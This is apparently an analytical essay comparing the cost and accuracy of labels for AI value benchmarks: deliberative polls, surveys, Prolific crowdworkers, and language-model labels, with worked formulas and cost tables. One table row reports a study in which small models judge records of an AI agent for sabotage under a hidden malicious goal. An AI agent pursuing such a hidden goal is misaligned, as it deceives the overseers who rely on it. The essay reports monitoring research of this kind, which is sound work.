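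Some of a survey's price goes towards getting answers from groups that rarely respond. For a survey in August, Pew Research Center (2026) offered between $5 and $20 per person, with the larger amounts meant for these groups.

Opt-in panels can match the population's age and education too, but nobody can calculate a given person's chance of joining. According to Hillygus and colleagues, some survey researchers reject any claim that such samples are representative, while others accept the samples for some purposes if the firm is open about its methods. A comparison of nine opt-in panels found large differences in accuracy.

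The buyer may also have to do work that the low price doesn't cover. Olson and colleagues describe a study in which collecting data with opt-in methods was no cheaper on average, and managing and processing the data took substantially more time.

Members of both kinds of panel can become practised respondents. The online participants in the 2012 election survey came from a probability panel and had already taken an average of 324 surveys. Hillygus and colleagues cite research in which frequent survey-takers had stronger and more consistent attitudes, so panel members' answers may be steadier than the general public's.

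### Adding information without discussion

YouGov will show a video to 1,000 adults for $500 per 30 seconds, so a client can add the briefing that an ordinary survey lacks. A three-minute briefing, one question and the entry fee would cost $3,800, or $3.80 per judgment, not counting the cost of making the video.

That is close to the $3,350 for an online deliberated verdict in the middle case, which includes $1,800 for preparing the briefing. The survey would supply 1,000 briefed opinions instead of 48, but its respondents would not have heard a stranger's objection or had to defend their own views. The video is probably the better purchase for a benchmark maker who mainly worries that people lack facts. It does much less for an item where people need to hear how others would be affected.

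### Using answers that already exist

The cheapest way to get survey answers is to reuse data that somebody else has paid for. Researchers had run about 600 surveys on the Understanding America Study by January 2024, and anyone who signs a data agreement can download most of the results for free. RAND normally releases data from its parents' panel after a year. The American National Election Studies also publish their data, so a benchmark maker can use answers from interviews that cost $3,050 each.

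Someone still has to find suitable questions, check their wording and calculate the weighted results. If we assume this takes half an hour per question at $75 an hour, an item costs $37.50, or less than four cents per judgment with 1,000 respondents.

The benchmark can then cover only what earlier researchers asked. They asked much more about taxes and abortion than about whether a chatbot should discourage a lonely user from relying on it. If an old question is reworded to fit a new situation, the recorded answers no longer correspond to it. Opinions may also have changed since the survey. A model may have seen the published results in training and could reproduce them from memory.

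If existing surveys covered half of the 1,000 one-line items, the total cost would be $66,250, only 27% less than asking every item afresh. The other half would need 2,500 respondents and cost $47,500 on the probability panel, and preparing the old questions would cost $18,750.

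## What does a crowdworker label cost?

When no existing survey covers a question, paid online workers are usually the cheapest people to ask. At $12 an hour, one worker's rating of a short moral scenario costs about 37 cents, including the platform's fee and an allowance for unusable answers. A label made from three ratings costs about $1.10, and one made from 100 costs $37.

### Building the price

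Crowdwork keeps the pay term from the deliberation formula, N·t·w (people × hours each × hourly pay), and adds the platform's fee and the cost of answers that researchers pay for but can't use:

Cost per label = N·t·w·(1 + f)/u

Here f is the fee as a share of workers' pay, and u is the share of paid judgments that the researcher keeps.

According to *What is your pricing?*, Prolific recommends that researchers pay workers at least $12 an hour and requires at least $8. Its fee is a third of workers' pay for universities and non-profits, and about 43% for companies. Prolific charges nothing for workers who give up or run out of time, and nothing extra for what it calls a representative sample.

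Suppose a university researcher runs a 25-minute session, with five minutes of instructions and 20 scenarios that take a minute each. The worker earns $5 and Prolific takes $1.67, so each judgment costs 33 cents. If the researcher has to discard a tenth of the answers, each remaining one costs 37 cents, or 40 cents for a company.

With one-line questions that take 20 seconds each, the same session would cost 17 cents per usable judgment. Instructions would take up 43% of the paid time, so it makes sense to give each worker more than 20 short questions.

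A researcher who underestimates how long a study takes may have to pay more. Prolific pays everyone in a study the same amount, which the researcher bases on an estimated completion time. Prolific then calculates the hourly rate from the median time people took. If a session planned for 20 minutes takes 30, a $4 payment works out to $8 an hour instead of $12, and $8 is the lowest rate allowed.

### The end of Mechanical Turk

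Many published crowdwork prices, including the 30 and 50 cents per annotation in *Judgment Sieve*, come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on 30 September 2026. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026), customers can also no longer hire its workers through two other Amazon services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI.

Amazon Mechanical Turk was cheap because buyers set the workers' pay, and many paid very little. Its fees did not make it cheaper than Prolific in every case. Mechanical Turk's *Pricing* lists a final fee of 20% of workers' pay, or 40% for tasks with ten or more workers. At $12 an hour, each one-minute judgment would have cost 24 cents on a task with three workers and 28 cents on a task with ten, compared with 27 cents for a university on Prolific.

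Prolific doesn't seem to have raised its prices in response. An older version of its pricing page, *Get expert human feedback, fast*, lists the same fees and minimum pay.

Low pay explains much of the variation in published prices. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) priced one job under five payment schemes in *CrowdAgent*, which describes a system that divides labelling between people and models. The job, which works out to about 3,500 items, was to judge how a sentence relates to an image. The human labels would have cost $35 to $737 depending on the scheme, or 1 to 21 cents per item.

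The cheapest scheme, a 2008 experiment, paid one cent for ten annotations. If each annotation took ten seconds, as Qin and colleagues assume for schemes that pay by time, workers earned 36 cents an hour. The Chinese platform Youling charged 1.5 cents for a simple item, or $5.40 an hour on the same assumption. Both rates are below Prolific's minimum. Youling charged $1.50 for an item that needed specialist knowledge, such as diagnosing COVID-19.

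### Three workers for 41 pence

For *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues hired 30 German-speaking workers on Prolific to label sentences from restaurant reviews. Each worker labelled 200 sentences at £9 an hour. This cost about £828 including fees, or £0.14 per judgment and £0.41 for a sentence labelled by three workers. If the researchers paid Prolific's academic fee, each worker received about £20.70, which covers about 41 seconds per sentence at the hourly rate.

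The £0.41 is an average over two tasks of very different difficulty. In the easier one, workers chose what a sentence was about, such as food or service, and whether the reviewer liked it. Their agreement with one another averaged 79 out of 100. In the harder task they also marked the exact words, and agreement fell to 32. Two experts scored 72 on the harder task, but with a different set of sentences.

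Rating a moral scenario on a scale is mechanically closer to the easier task, so £0.41 is a reasonable guide to the price of three ratings. At the report's rates, three 41-second judgments would cost slightly more in dollars, mainly because $12 an hour was worth about £9 and the instructions are extra.

### Paying for answers nobody can use

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) paid Prolific workers £15 an hour to decide whether the word "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, one specific person or nobody in particular. Workers labelled 48 comments in about an hour, at a cost of $40.98 per 100 labels. But Hartmann kept the answers of only 18 of the 41 workers who had listed English-language skills, and still had to pay the other 23. This raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable labels.

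Most of that increase came from Hartmann's choice of whom to keep. Hartmann first dropped anyone who did worse than chance on a few comments that served as attention checks, then kept only the more accurate half of the rest. That left 20 people, including two local students, so about 40 of the original 48 crowdworkers and students must have passed the attention checks. If the eight or so who failed were all crowdworkers, dropping only them would have raised the cost to about $51.

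The published figures also appear to leave out Prolific's fee, since £15 for 48 comments comes to about $41 per 100 comments without it, at $1.31 to the pound. With the academic fee, the cost would be about $55 per 100 before exclusions and $124 after.

Local students cost $68.75 per 100 examples. They were right 81% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the crowdworkers, though there were too few students to rule out chance. The crowdworkers still cost less per 100 correct answers, at $59.82 against $85.13 for the students.

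Researchers can't select workers this way for a value benchmark, because its items have no correct answers. Keeping only the workers who agree with an expected answer would remove the dissenters whose opinions the benchmark is supposed to record. Researchers can still discard workers who fail a comprehension question or answer impossibly fast. The share of workers lost should then be closer to the fifth who may have failed Hartmann's attention checks than to the 56% who were excluded. If a fifth were lost, the 33-cent judgment would cost 42 cents.

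Screening workers can reduce the waste. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) had workers label three practice conversations with chatbots and showed them their mistakes. Workers could go on to the real work only if they made at most one or two mistakes, depending on the task, on the third conversation.

Workers should be paid for such a test, so it doesn't always save money. If it adds five minutes to a 25-minute session and catches every bad worker, it saves money only when more than a fifth of workers would otherwise give unusable answers.

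### Relevance is cheaper than opinion

The ValuePrism dataset contains GPT-4's lists of values, rights and duties that might matter in 31,000 everyday situations, such as lying to protect a friend's feelings. For *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) paid $4,680 to have three workers check the lists for 3,000 of the situations, or $1.56 per situation. Each situation has about seven values, rights and duties, so the cost was about 7 cents for one worker's judgment and 22 cents for a label based on three judgments.

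This is the price of rating whether a value is relevant and well explained, not of making a moral judgment. The researchers deliberately did not ask workers for their own views of the situation. A worker can see that honesty matters when someone lies to a friend without deciding whether the lie is wrong. All three workers approved 91% of the entries, so three were probably enough.

In a second study from the same project, Sorensen and colleagues did ask for opinions. They had 613 people say whether they agreed with 683 values, rights and duties across 100 situations. The study cost $3,562.95 for about 31,000 answers, or 11 cents each. Around 45 people rated each value, right or duty, so a label combining their answers cost $5.22.

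A single opinion cost about 50% more than a single relevance check, but the label cost about 24 times as much, almost entirely because 45 people rated each entry instead of three.

People agreed with the entries 81% of the time on average, but only 8% agreed that tenants might have a duty of gratitude to tip their landlord.

### How many raters a contested item needs

Extra judgments on a factual item can help find the correct answer. In Hartmann's study, where each comment had a correct answer, a majority vote among the crowdworkers and students was right 86% of the time, well above the average crowdworker. If people are divided over a value item, the benchmark needs to record that division, and a majority vote discards it.

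Three votes can't measure how much of a population supports a proposal, because the result can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If the population is evenly split, three randomly chosen raters will all agree a quarter of the time. If 60% of people support the proposal, a majority of the three will oppose it 35% of the time. With 100 raters, the chance that a majority opposes it is under 2%.

The standard error of a share is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the true share and N is the number of raters. It is largest when opinion is evenly split. The table uses the unrounded values of the 17-cent and 37-cent costs per judgment calculated earlier.

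| Raters per item | Standard error at an even split | Cost of a one-line item | Cost of a one-minute scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 percentage points | $0.52 | $1.11 |
| 10 | 16 points | $1.73 | $3.70 |
| 30 | 9 points | $5.19 | $11.11 |
| 100 | 5 points | $17.28 | $37.04 |

Halving the error takes four times as many raters. Thirty raters are enough to tell an even split from a strong consensus, but a researcher who needs to distinguish 50% support from 60% should pay for at least 100.

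At 100 raters, crowdwork loses much of its price advantage over an opt-in survey panel. The panel would cost about $18 for a one-line item and $50 for a scenario. Both are still far cheaper than deliberation. Forty-eight crowdworkers would rate a scenario for about $18, while the middle estimate for an online deliberated verdict is $3,350.

The standard errors assume a random sample of the population, but crowdworkers, like the members of opt-in panels, are volunteers.

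Comparing groups takes even more raters. One ValuePrism entry suggested that redistributing land from rich to poor might lead to more efficient use of it. Eleven of 14 liberals agreed, but none of the three conservatives did. Sorensen and colleagues chose this example because the gap was unusually large, so some of it is probably due to chance. Overall, they found no significant differences between demographic groups after correcting for the number of tests. To measure two groups with a standard error of 5 points each, a researcher would need 100 raters from each group, which would cost $74 per scenario.

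Researchers can save money by starting with ten raters and adding 90 only when fewer than nine of them agree. If three scenarios in ten need the second round, the average cost per scenario falls from $37 to about $14. This method will miss some contested scenarios, because even when opinion is split 70 to 30, there is about a 15% chance that nine or more of the first ten raters will agree.

### Workers who ask a chatbot

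A worker can paste a scenario into a chatbot and copy its answer. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI to complete jobs. That figure is old and comes from a platform that has closed, so it is a poor estimate for Prolific today. But Donhauser and colleagues told their workers not to use outside help and still couldn't rule out that some had used language models.

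If researchers could identify every copied answer, copying would only raise their costs. With 46% of answers copied, each uncopied judgment would cost 62 cents instead of 33, assuming researchers had to pay for the copied answers too.

Undetected chatbot answers do more damage, because they change the label. Suppose people are evenly split on an item, chatbots support it 90% of the time, and a fifth of the workers use one. Measured support will be about 58% instead of 50%. That 8-point error is larger than the 5-point standard error with 100 raters, and adding more workers won't reduce it. The benchmark would also be testing a model's values partly against other models' answers.

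Researchers might not notice that workers copied answers from a language model, because copying can make the data look better. When Donhauser and colleagues ran one model five times on their harder task, its answers had an agreement score of 90, compared with 32 for the crowdworkers. Unusually high agreement on a contested item may therefore be a reason to check the answers. The workers' low score suggests that few of them copied from the same model, though they could have copied from different ones.

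Prolific says it runs more than 40 checks on workers' identity and behaviour, but doesn't say how many chatbot answers those checks miss. Watching people work over video costs more. If one supervisor earning $75 an hour watches ten workers, the cost of each judgment rises from 33 cents to about 49 cents. This is cheaper than discarding chatbot answers once they make up about a third of the total. It may be worth paying for even when the share is lower, because it can prevent copying that nobody would have detected afterwards.

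## What does a model-generated label cost?

A mid-priced language model labels an item for about 0.7 cents, while one crowdworker's rating of a short moral scenario costs about 37 cents. Long reasoning and repeated answers can push the model's price above the crowdworker's, but for most benchmarks the largest cost is checking the labels against people's answers.

### Counting tokens

Developers charge for their models by the token, a small piece of text such as a short word or part of a longer one. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) uses OpenAI's rule of thumb that 750 words make about 1,000 tokens. OpenAI charges a higher rate for output, the text a model generates, than for input, the text it receives.

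Suppose a model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. An item with 2,000 tokens in and 300 out costs:

2,000 × $2/1,000,000 + 300 × $10/1,000,000 = $0.004 + $0.003 = $0.007

Two thousand tokens is about 1,500 words. A 160-word scenario uses about 210 tokens, which leaves room for instructions and a two-page briefing. Once somebody has written the briefing, showing it to a model costs almost nothing.

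GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both had these prices in October 2026. The table applies OpenAI's and Anthropic's list prices to the same item. "Long reasoning" means 14,500 output tokens instead of 300.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | One short answer | One answer with long reasoning | Five answers with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.00035 | $0.007 | $0.04 |
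| GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.007 | $0.15 | $0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.014 | $0.30 | $1.49 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.028 | $0.60 | $2.98 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.035 | $0.75 | $3.73 |

At $0.007 each, short answers for a set as large as VAL-Bench would cost $805, compared with about $144 million for deliberated verdicts.

Anthropic charges half price for requests that can wait. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it also charges only 5% of the normal input price for text repeated from a recent request. If 1,700 of the 2,000 input tokens are the same instructions every time, the two discounts lower the price of a label from $0.007 to about $0.002.

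### Long reasoning and repeated answers

Many models now generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which developers bill as output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort and a limit of 128,000 output tokens. A label that reached the limit would cost $6.42.

The 14,500 tokens in the table are a more realistic high figure. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, averaged about that much output when checking difficult mathematical solutions for mistakes, and output made up 92% of the bill. A moral scenario probably takes less reasoning than an olympiad proof, but it's worth measuring the output on a few items before running a thousand.

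One GPT-6 Astra label produced with long reasoning costs about as much as two crowdworkers' ratings of a scenario.

A model's output varies from run to run, so researchers ask for several answers and usually keep the most common one. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) used GPT-4 to label the parts of about 200 scientific abstracts, with five runs at each of two randomness settings. The ten runs cost $122.08, or $0.61 per abstract, while a single run would have cost about $0.06 per abstract. At GPT-6 Sol's prices, the same tokens for all ten runs would cost $12.82.

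### What researchers have paid

The best-known price for a model's label comes from Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli's *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023). They had gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, classify 6,183 tweets and news articles, using the same instructions they had given to trained research assistants and Mechanical Turk workers. Each label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price on Mechanical Turk. The model's agreement with the research assistants was also about 25 percentage points higher, on average, than the crowdworkers'.

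None of these tasks required the model to judge what is right or fair. In one, it had to decide whether a tweet supported repealing Section 230, the US law on internet companies' liability for what their users post. Recognising someone else's opinion in this way is a different task from supplying the opinion a population would hold.

Gilardi and colleagues also measured accuracy only on texts that both research assistants had labelled the same way. This makes sense when the aim is to count errors. On a value benchmark, the same filter would remove the items people disagree about, where a model's label most needs checking.

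The model gave the same label twice 91% of the time at its default setting and 97% of the time with less randomness. Pairs of Mechanical Turk workers agreed 56% of the time. Five runs of one model are therefore a poor substitute for five people, because they measure how much the model's output varies, not how divided a population is.

A researcher who needs that division can prompt the model with descriptions of different people. Forty-eight such prompts would cost 34 cents at GPT-6 Sol's prices, less than one judgment from a crowdworker. However, Wali and Tayyab's results suggest that the model's answers may not shift after a briefing as people's do.

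Prices have since both risen and fallen. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* estimates that labeling 620,000 texts with a commercial model would have cost $8,990 in 2024, or about 1.5 cents each. It suggests having the model label only 1,000 texts, for under $15, and training a small classifier on them to label the rest. GPT-6 Luna could now label all 620,000 for about $109.

Donhauser and colleagues estimate that labeling a sentence in 2026 costs $0.0025 with a model run on their own computers and $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model. Their three crowdworkers cost £0.41 per sentence, or about $0.55, so GPT-5.2 Pro was only about a third cheaper. The $0.36 corresponds to roughly 9,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, which would now cost $0.14 on GPT-6 Astra and about $0.0014 on GPT-6 Luna.

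Donhauser and colleagues ran their own model five times per sentence. If their token estimate covers only one run, both of their prices should be five times higher.

At the cheap end, Hartmann cites two linguists who paid $104 in fees to label more than 140,000 lines of text with GPT-5, less than a tenth of a cent per line. Hartmann warns against treating such fees as the full cost, because AI companies currently sell at a loss. Even if prices rose tenfold, a short answer from GPT-6 Sol would cost only 7 cents.

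### Labels from models that discuss an item

Several models can also discuss an item before they settle on a label, which looks more like deliberation than a single answer does. Two studies from August and September 2026 tested this.

Each item in *Reasoning Jury* was a long solution to a competition math problem, and human experts had already marked the faulty steps. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, independently listed the mistakes. In one version, another model call merged the three lists. In the other, a moderator model chose which copy should speak next and asked it to defend or concede a point. The moderator never saw the problem or the solution, which was meant to keep it from introducing its own view. The discussion ended when all three copies agreed, a full round produced no new argument, or the copies began to repeat themselves.

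| Method | Model calls per solution | Cost per solution | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 1 | $0.396 | 73.7 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, lists merged | 4 | $0.033 | 80.3 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, with discussion | About 11 | $0.062 | 82.3 |

The score combines the share of faulty steps found with the share of sound steps left alone.

The panel was cheap because its models had low token prices. Discussion used 7.6 times as many tokens as the single Claude call, but gpt-oss-120b cost $0.62 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude. If Claude had generated all the discussion, each solution would have cost about $2.41. Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4 alone scored 83.9, slightly higher than the panel.

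Most of the improvement came from combining every model's list of mistakes, without any discussion. Discussion did better than this in only four of six panels.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, used three small models from different companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model first answered alone. The three then exchanged messages for up to ten rounds, with instructions to try to reach a consensus. The messages averaged seven words. In three of the four tasks, each model then answered again on its own.

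| Task | Items | Standard for a correct answer | Did one model alone beat the group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the number of disks in a jar | 14 photographs | The actual number | Yes, Gemini |
| Judge machine-learning papers | 100 papers | The conference's decision | Yes, Claude |
| Spot sabotage by an AI agent | 50 records | Whether the agent had a hidden malicious goal | No clear difference |
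| Forecast the 2026 football World Cup | 44 events | The results | Yes, Gemini |

In all four tasks, the groups' agreed answers were more accurate than the averages of their members' first answers. The football forecasts were about as good as a real-money prediction market's, though the models had no news from the year before the tournament. A single model beat the group in three tasks, but it wasn't always the same model, so a researcher couldn't have known in advance which one to use.

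Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues had three copies of one model discuss their answers in two tasks, and in neither did the discussion improve on the average of the copies' answers. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues found that three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 13 points higher with discussion than the best copy alone. These results don't necessarily conflict, because only the first study compared discussion with an average. Both fit the view that several answers from one model are better than one, and that discussion adds little beyond combining them.

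A discussion with three first answers, 30 short messages and three final answers takes 36 model calls. With 2,000 input tokens per call, it costs about 16 cents per item at GPT-6 Sol's prices.

Neither study shows what people would conclude after deliberating. Researchers scored the models on tasks that all had a correct, or at least official, answer. For a value item, the equivalent would be the result of a real deliberation, and neither study held one. The simulated debate about South Korea's reactors was a closer test, and exchanging arguments made little difference to the average there.

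The models also ended up agreeing almost completely. In the sabotage task, 417 of 447 final private ratings matched the group's agreed score exactly. A label from these models would therefore contain hardly any of the disagreement that a deliberative poll records.

### What list prices leave out

Somebody has to write and test the prompt. Gilardi and colleagues' model judged the relevance of only 59% of the tweets in one set correctly, which they attribute to a prompt that lacked examples of a common type of tweet. Newer models may work well with less careful prompts. Hartmann used one prompt for every model without trying alternatives, and the best model still labelled 94.5% of the pronouns correctly. If we allow two days of work at $75 an hour, the prompt costs $1,200.

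The labels also need checking against a *validation set*, a sample of items that people have labelled. Donhauser and colleagues had two experts label 924 sentences independently, in five batches. After each batch they discussed their disagreements and tightened the instructions, and they later revised 48 of the sentences. This was possible because each sentence had a correct label that the experts could agree on.

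A value benchmark has to sample opinion instead. With 100 crowdworkers rating each scenario at 37 cents per rating, a validation set of 100 scenarios costs about $3,700. If the model matches the majority on 80 of them, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 72% to 88%. A set of 924 scenarios would narrow the margin to less than 3 points either way but cost about $34,200, nearly as much as having crowdworkers label every item in a 1,000-item benchmark.

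A validation set can also reveal faults in the questions. Hartmann's instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many of the human annotators chose a different category, and Hartmann revised the scheme because of their comments. The language models mostly followed the instructions as written. In a benchmark without human answers, a badly worded scenario could go unnoticed.

Finally, once a developer retires a model, its earlier labels remain usable, but researchers can't use it to label new items. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which lets customers train their own versions of its models, and existing versions will work only until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. Commercial providers can also change a model's settings without announcing it, as Hartmann points out, so a model may produce different labels under the same name. Researchers can avoid both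 problems by keeping a downloaded copy of an open model, but they need suitable computers to run it.

The table adds these costs for a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios. The staff hours are assumptions, and the totals are arithmetic.

| Cost | Total | Per item |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees, one short answer per item | $7 | $0.007 |
| Prompt development, 16 hours at $75 | $1,200 | $1.20 |
| Validation set, 100 scenarios with 100 crowdworkers each | $3,704 | $3.70 |
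| One relabelling, with a day of staff time to adjust and check it | $607 | $0.61 |
| Total | $5,518 | $5.52 |

Model fees are about 0.1% of the total. The labels still cost much less than the $37,000 it would take to have 100 crowdworkers label each item in the benchmark.

The saving is harder to get if the labels are supposed to represent deliberated opinion, because the validation set must contain deliberated verdicts. One hundred verdicts cost $335,000 at $3,350 each, the middle estimate for online deliberation. That raises the cost of the model-labelled benchmark to about $337 per item.

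### Can a model's label test a model?

If a benchmark's labels come from another model, a high score shows only that the tested model agrees with the one that wrote the labels. They may agree because both reflect what people think, or because both misjudge it in the same way. Shared mistakes are likely, since developers train their models on much of the same text.

If the labelling model disagrees with most people on 20% of a set of yes-or-no items, a tested model that matches the majority on every item will score 80%, while one that makes the same mistakes as the labelling model will score 100%. The benchmark ranks the worse model first, and using more items won't correct the order.

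Donhauser and colleagues ran into a mild form of this problem because they used the same model, Gemma 3 27B, to label training data and as one of the systems they tested. On their harder task, Gemma scored 65.6 when the examples in its prompt had its own labels and 63.4 when they had an expert's. The other three systems all did better with the expert's labels. The researchers could still see how well each system did because they calculated the final scores against human labels, a check that a benchmark with only model-generated labels lacks.

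Defenders of model labels can reply that a label doesn't have to come from a person if somebody has measured, on a validation set, how often the model's labels match people's. This seems right to me in principle, but the measured rate applies only to similar items and the same population.

 

It also applies only to the kind of human answer in the validation set. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) had 2,159 people judge everyday disputes, then showed some of them how other people had voted. Afterward, 15.9% of their judgments changed or became less confident, compared with 5.3% in a control group. If seeing only a percentage can have this effect, a weekend of briefing and debate may too, and a model that matches people's first answers may not match their later ones.

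An average rate of agreement can also hide where the disagreements are. A model that agrees with people on 90% of items may still disagree with them on most of the contested ones. Researchers can use the validation set to correct statistically for some of the model's errors, but only if the set includes enough contested items.

In the same study, Chen and colleagues used a language model only to classify whether Reddit users sounded certain in the comments accompanying their 54,827 verdicts on 135 disputes. At $0.007 per comment, this would cost about $384. This division of work is safer because people made all the moral judgments, so a benchmark built this way could test a model without relying on another model's values.

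## When is a cheaper label an adequate substitute?

One deliberated verdict at $3,350 costs as much as about 90 crowdworker labels with 100 ratings each. That comparison can mislead because a crowdworker label estimates people's first answers, whereas a deliberated verdict estimates the answers they would give after briefing and discussion, which Fishkin and colleagues call considered judgments.

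Even if a benchmark maker wants considered judgments, a cheap label may be good enough when deliberation would hardly have changed people's answers.

### Sampling error and the gap

A sample of people differs from the whole population by chance. This is sampling error, and asking more people reduces it. A cheap label also has a *gap*, the distance between the answer it would give with unlimited respondents and the answer people would give after deliberating. Asking more people doesn't reduce the gap. The mean squared error combines the two:

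Mean squared error = gap² + variance/n

Here n is the number of people, and the variance measures how much their individual answers differ. For a yes-or-no item where a share p say yes, the variance is p(1 − p), or 0.25 at an even split.

A survey with a 10-point gap and unlimited respondents has a mean squared error of 0.10² = 0.01. Deliberators have no gap if the sample is representative and the briefing fair, so their mean squared error is 0.25/n. That equals 0.01 when n is 25, so 25 independent deliberators are as accurate as a survey of the entire country. Matching the survey takes 100 deliberators if the gap is 5 points and 625 if it is 2 points.

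Deliberators aren't independent, though, so these numbers have to be multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (g − 1)ρ, where g is the group size and ρ is the within-group correlation. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.45, which raises the number of deliberators from 25 to about 37.

| Gap | Independent deliberators needed | Groups of ten, ρ = 0.02 | Groups of ten, ρ = 0.05 | Cost at ρ = 0.05 |
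|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 25 | 30 | 37 | $3,100 |
| 5 points | 100 | 118 | 145 | $5,500 |
| 2 points | 625 | 738 | 907 | $22,100 |

The last column uses the middle estimate for online deliberation, which is $2,300 per item for fixed costs and briefing, plus about $22 per person.

The $3,350 deliberated verdict also has sampling error, because it comes from only 48 people, in groups of eight. If the correlation within groups is ρ = 0.05, they are equivalent to about 36 independent people, which gives a standard error of 8.4 points on an evenly split item. The $37 label from 100 crowdworkers has a standard error of 5 points on the same item, but it is also off by the gap between crowdworker and deliberated judgments. Measured by root-mean-square error, the crowdworker label is more accurate than the verdict if that gap is under about 6.7 points.

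The right value of ρ is uncertain. It was mostly below 0.02 in the AHRQ health trial, but discussion may influence a room's members more on other topics. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (*Beyond Polarization*, 2026) studied 116 online rooms from a 2021 event and used a language model to score each remark from 0 (opposed to the proposal) to 2 (supportive). When a room's average remark was half a point more supportive, its members' ratings rose by 0.8 points more on a scale from 0 to 10. Even people who said nothing about a proposal moved in the direction of their room.

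This doesn't prove that the remarks changed people's minds, since the briefing could have influenced both. But if room averages had a standard deviation of 0.8 points and individual ratings had one of 3 points, ρ would be about 0.07, and the number of deliberators would rise from 25 to 41.

### How far opinion moved in the health trial

In the AHRQ trial, the control group read the briefing materials without discussing them. Carman and colleagues tested both groups' knowledge before and after. The control group's average score rose from 39.8% to 47.9%, and the deliberators' from 38.3% to 50.6%. Reading alone therefore produced about two-thirds of the deliberators' gain.

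Attitudes changed much less. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 5, and the table shows the averages for the four deliberation methods combined.

| Attitude | Reading only | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the medical evidence is important | 4.4 → 4.4 | 4.4 → 4.5 |
| Research matters more than the doctor's knowledge of the patient | 2.7 → 2.6 | 2.6 → 2.8 |
| Evidence should come before preferences | 2.9 → 2.9 | 2.9 → 2.9 |
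| Insurers should require children's heart surgery at high-volume hospitals | 3.1 → 3.2 | 3.2 → 3.4 |
| Hospitals should need a high success rate to keep operating on children's hearts | 3.9 → 3.9 | 3.9 → 3.9 |
| Doctors should tell patients about hospitals with better results | 4.1 → 4.2 | 4.0 → 4.1 |

On the last three items, none of the four methods produced a statistically significant change compared with reading alone. This is surprising because every group discussed the case about hospitals. Carman and colleagues suggest that the case was too complex to move people in one direction. Some participants cared most about survival rates, while others valued personal care close to home.

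Across the six attitudes and four methods, the largest adjusted difference from the control group was 0.27 points, and 19 of the 24 differences were 0.15 points or less. Carman and colleagues' pooled table lists effects as large as 0.64, but those figures are close to the sum of the four methods' separate effects, and the averages above don't support them. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 1 point, a 48-person verdict would have a standard error of about 0.15 points even at ρ = 0.02. For most of these items, a large ordinary survey would therefore have been at least as accurate as a typical deliberated verdict, and far cheaper.

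The trial could still have missed real differences between the methods, because its designers recruited enough people to detect medium-sized effects for each method, and only 96 members of the three-day Citizens' Panel completed both surveys. The panel was also the only method that significantly changed views on whether evidence should come before preferences, so two hours of discussion may be too little to change attitudes that are harder to shift.

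### How far opinion moved at America in One Room

Opinion moved further at the Texas event. Helena's summary gives figures from before and after deliberation for 23 of the 47 proposals, and the median change among those 23 was 11 points.

| Change | Number of proposals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 points | 1 | Cover public college tuition for students who can't afford it: 47% → 43% |
| 5–9 points | 8 | Rejoin the Paris climate agreement: 64% → 70% |
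| 10–14 points | 7 | Repeal the Affordable Care Act: 35% → 25% |
| 15–19 points | 3 | Raise the federal minimum wage to $15: 54% → 39% |
| 20 points or more | 4 | Give each newborn a "baby bond": 43% → 13% |

The organisers chose these 23 as examples of "dramatic changes", so the other 24 probably changed less. Helena says the control group changed little, which suggests that the event caused most of the change. The summary doesn't give the control group's figures for each proposal, so the figures in the table can't be adjusted for them.

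If these changes are a fair measure of the gap, a label from 100 people who hadn't deliberated would be more accurate than a deliberated verdict from 48 people on only four of the 23 proposals. For the baby bond, where the gap is 30 points, two independent deliberators would be more accurate than a survey of any size.

A cheaper label is more often adequate if the benchmark records only which side has a majority. Helena reports the level of support for 22 of the proposals, and support crossed 50% during deliberation on only three: the minimum wage, visas for skilled workers, and the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement. An ordinary survey would have given the same majority label for the other 19.

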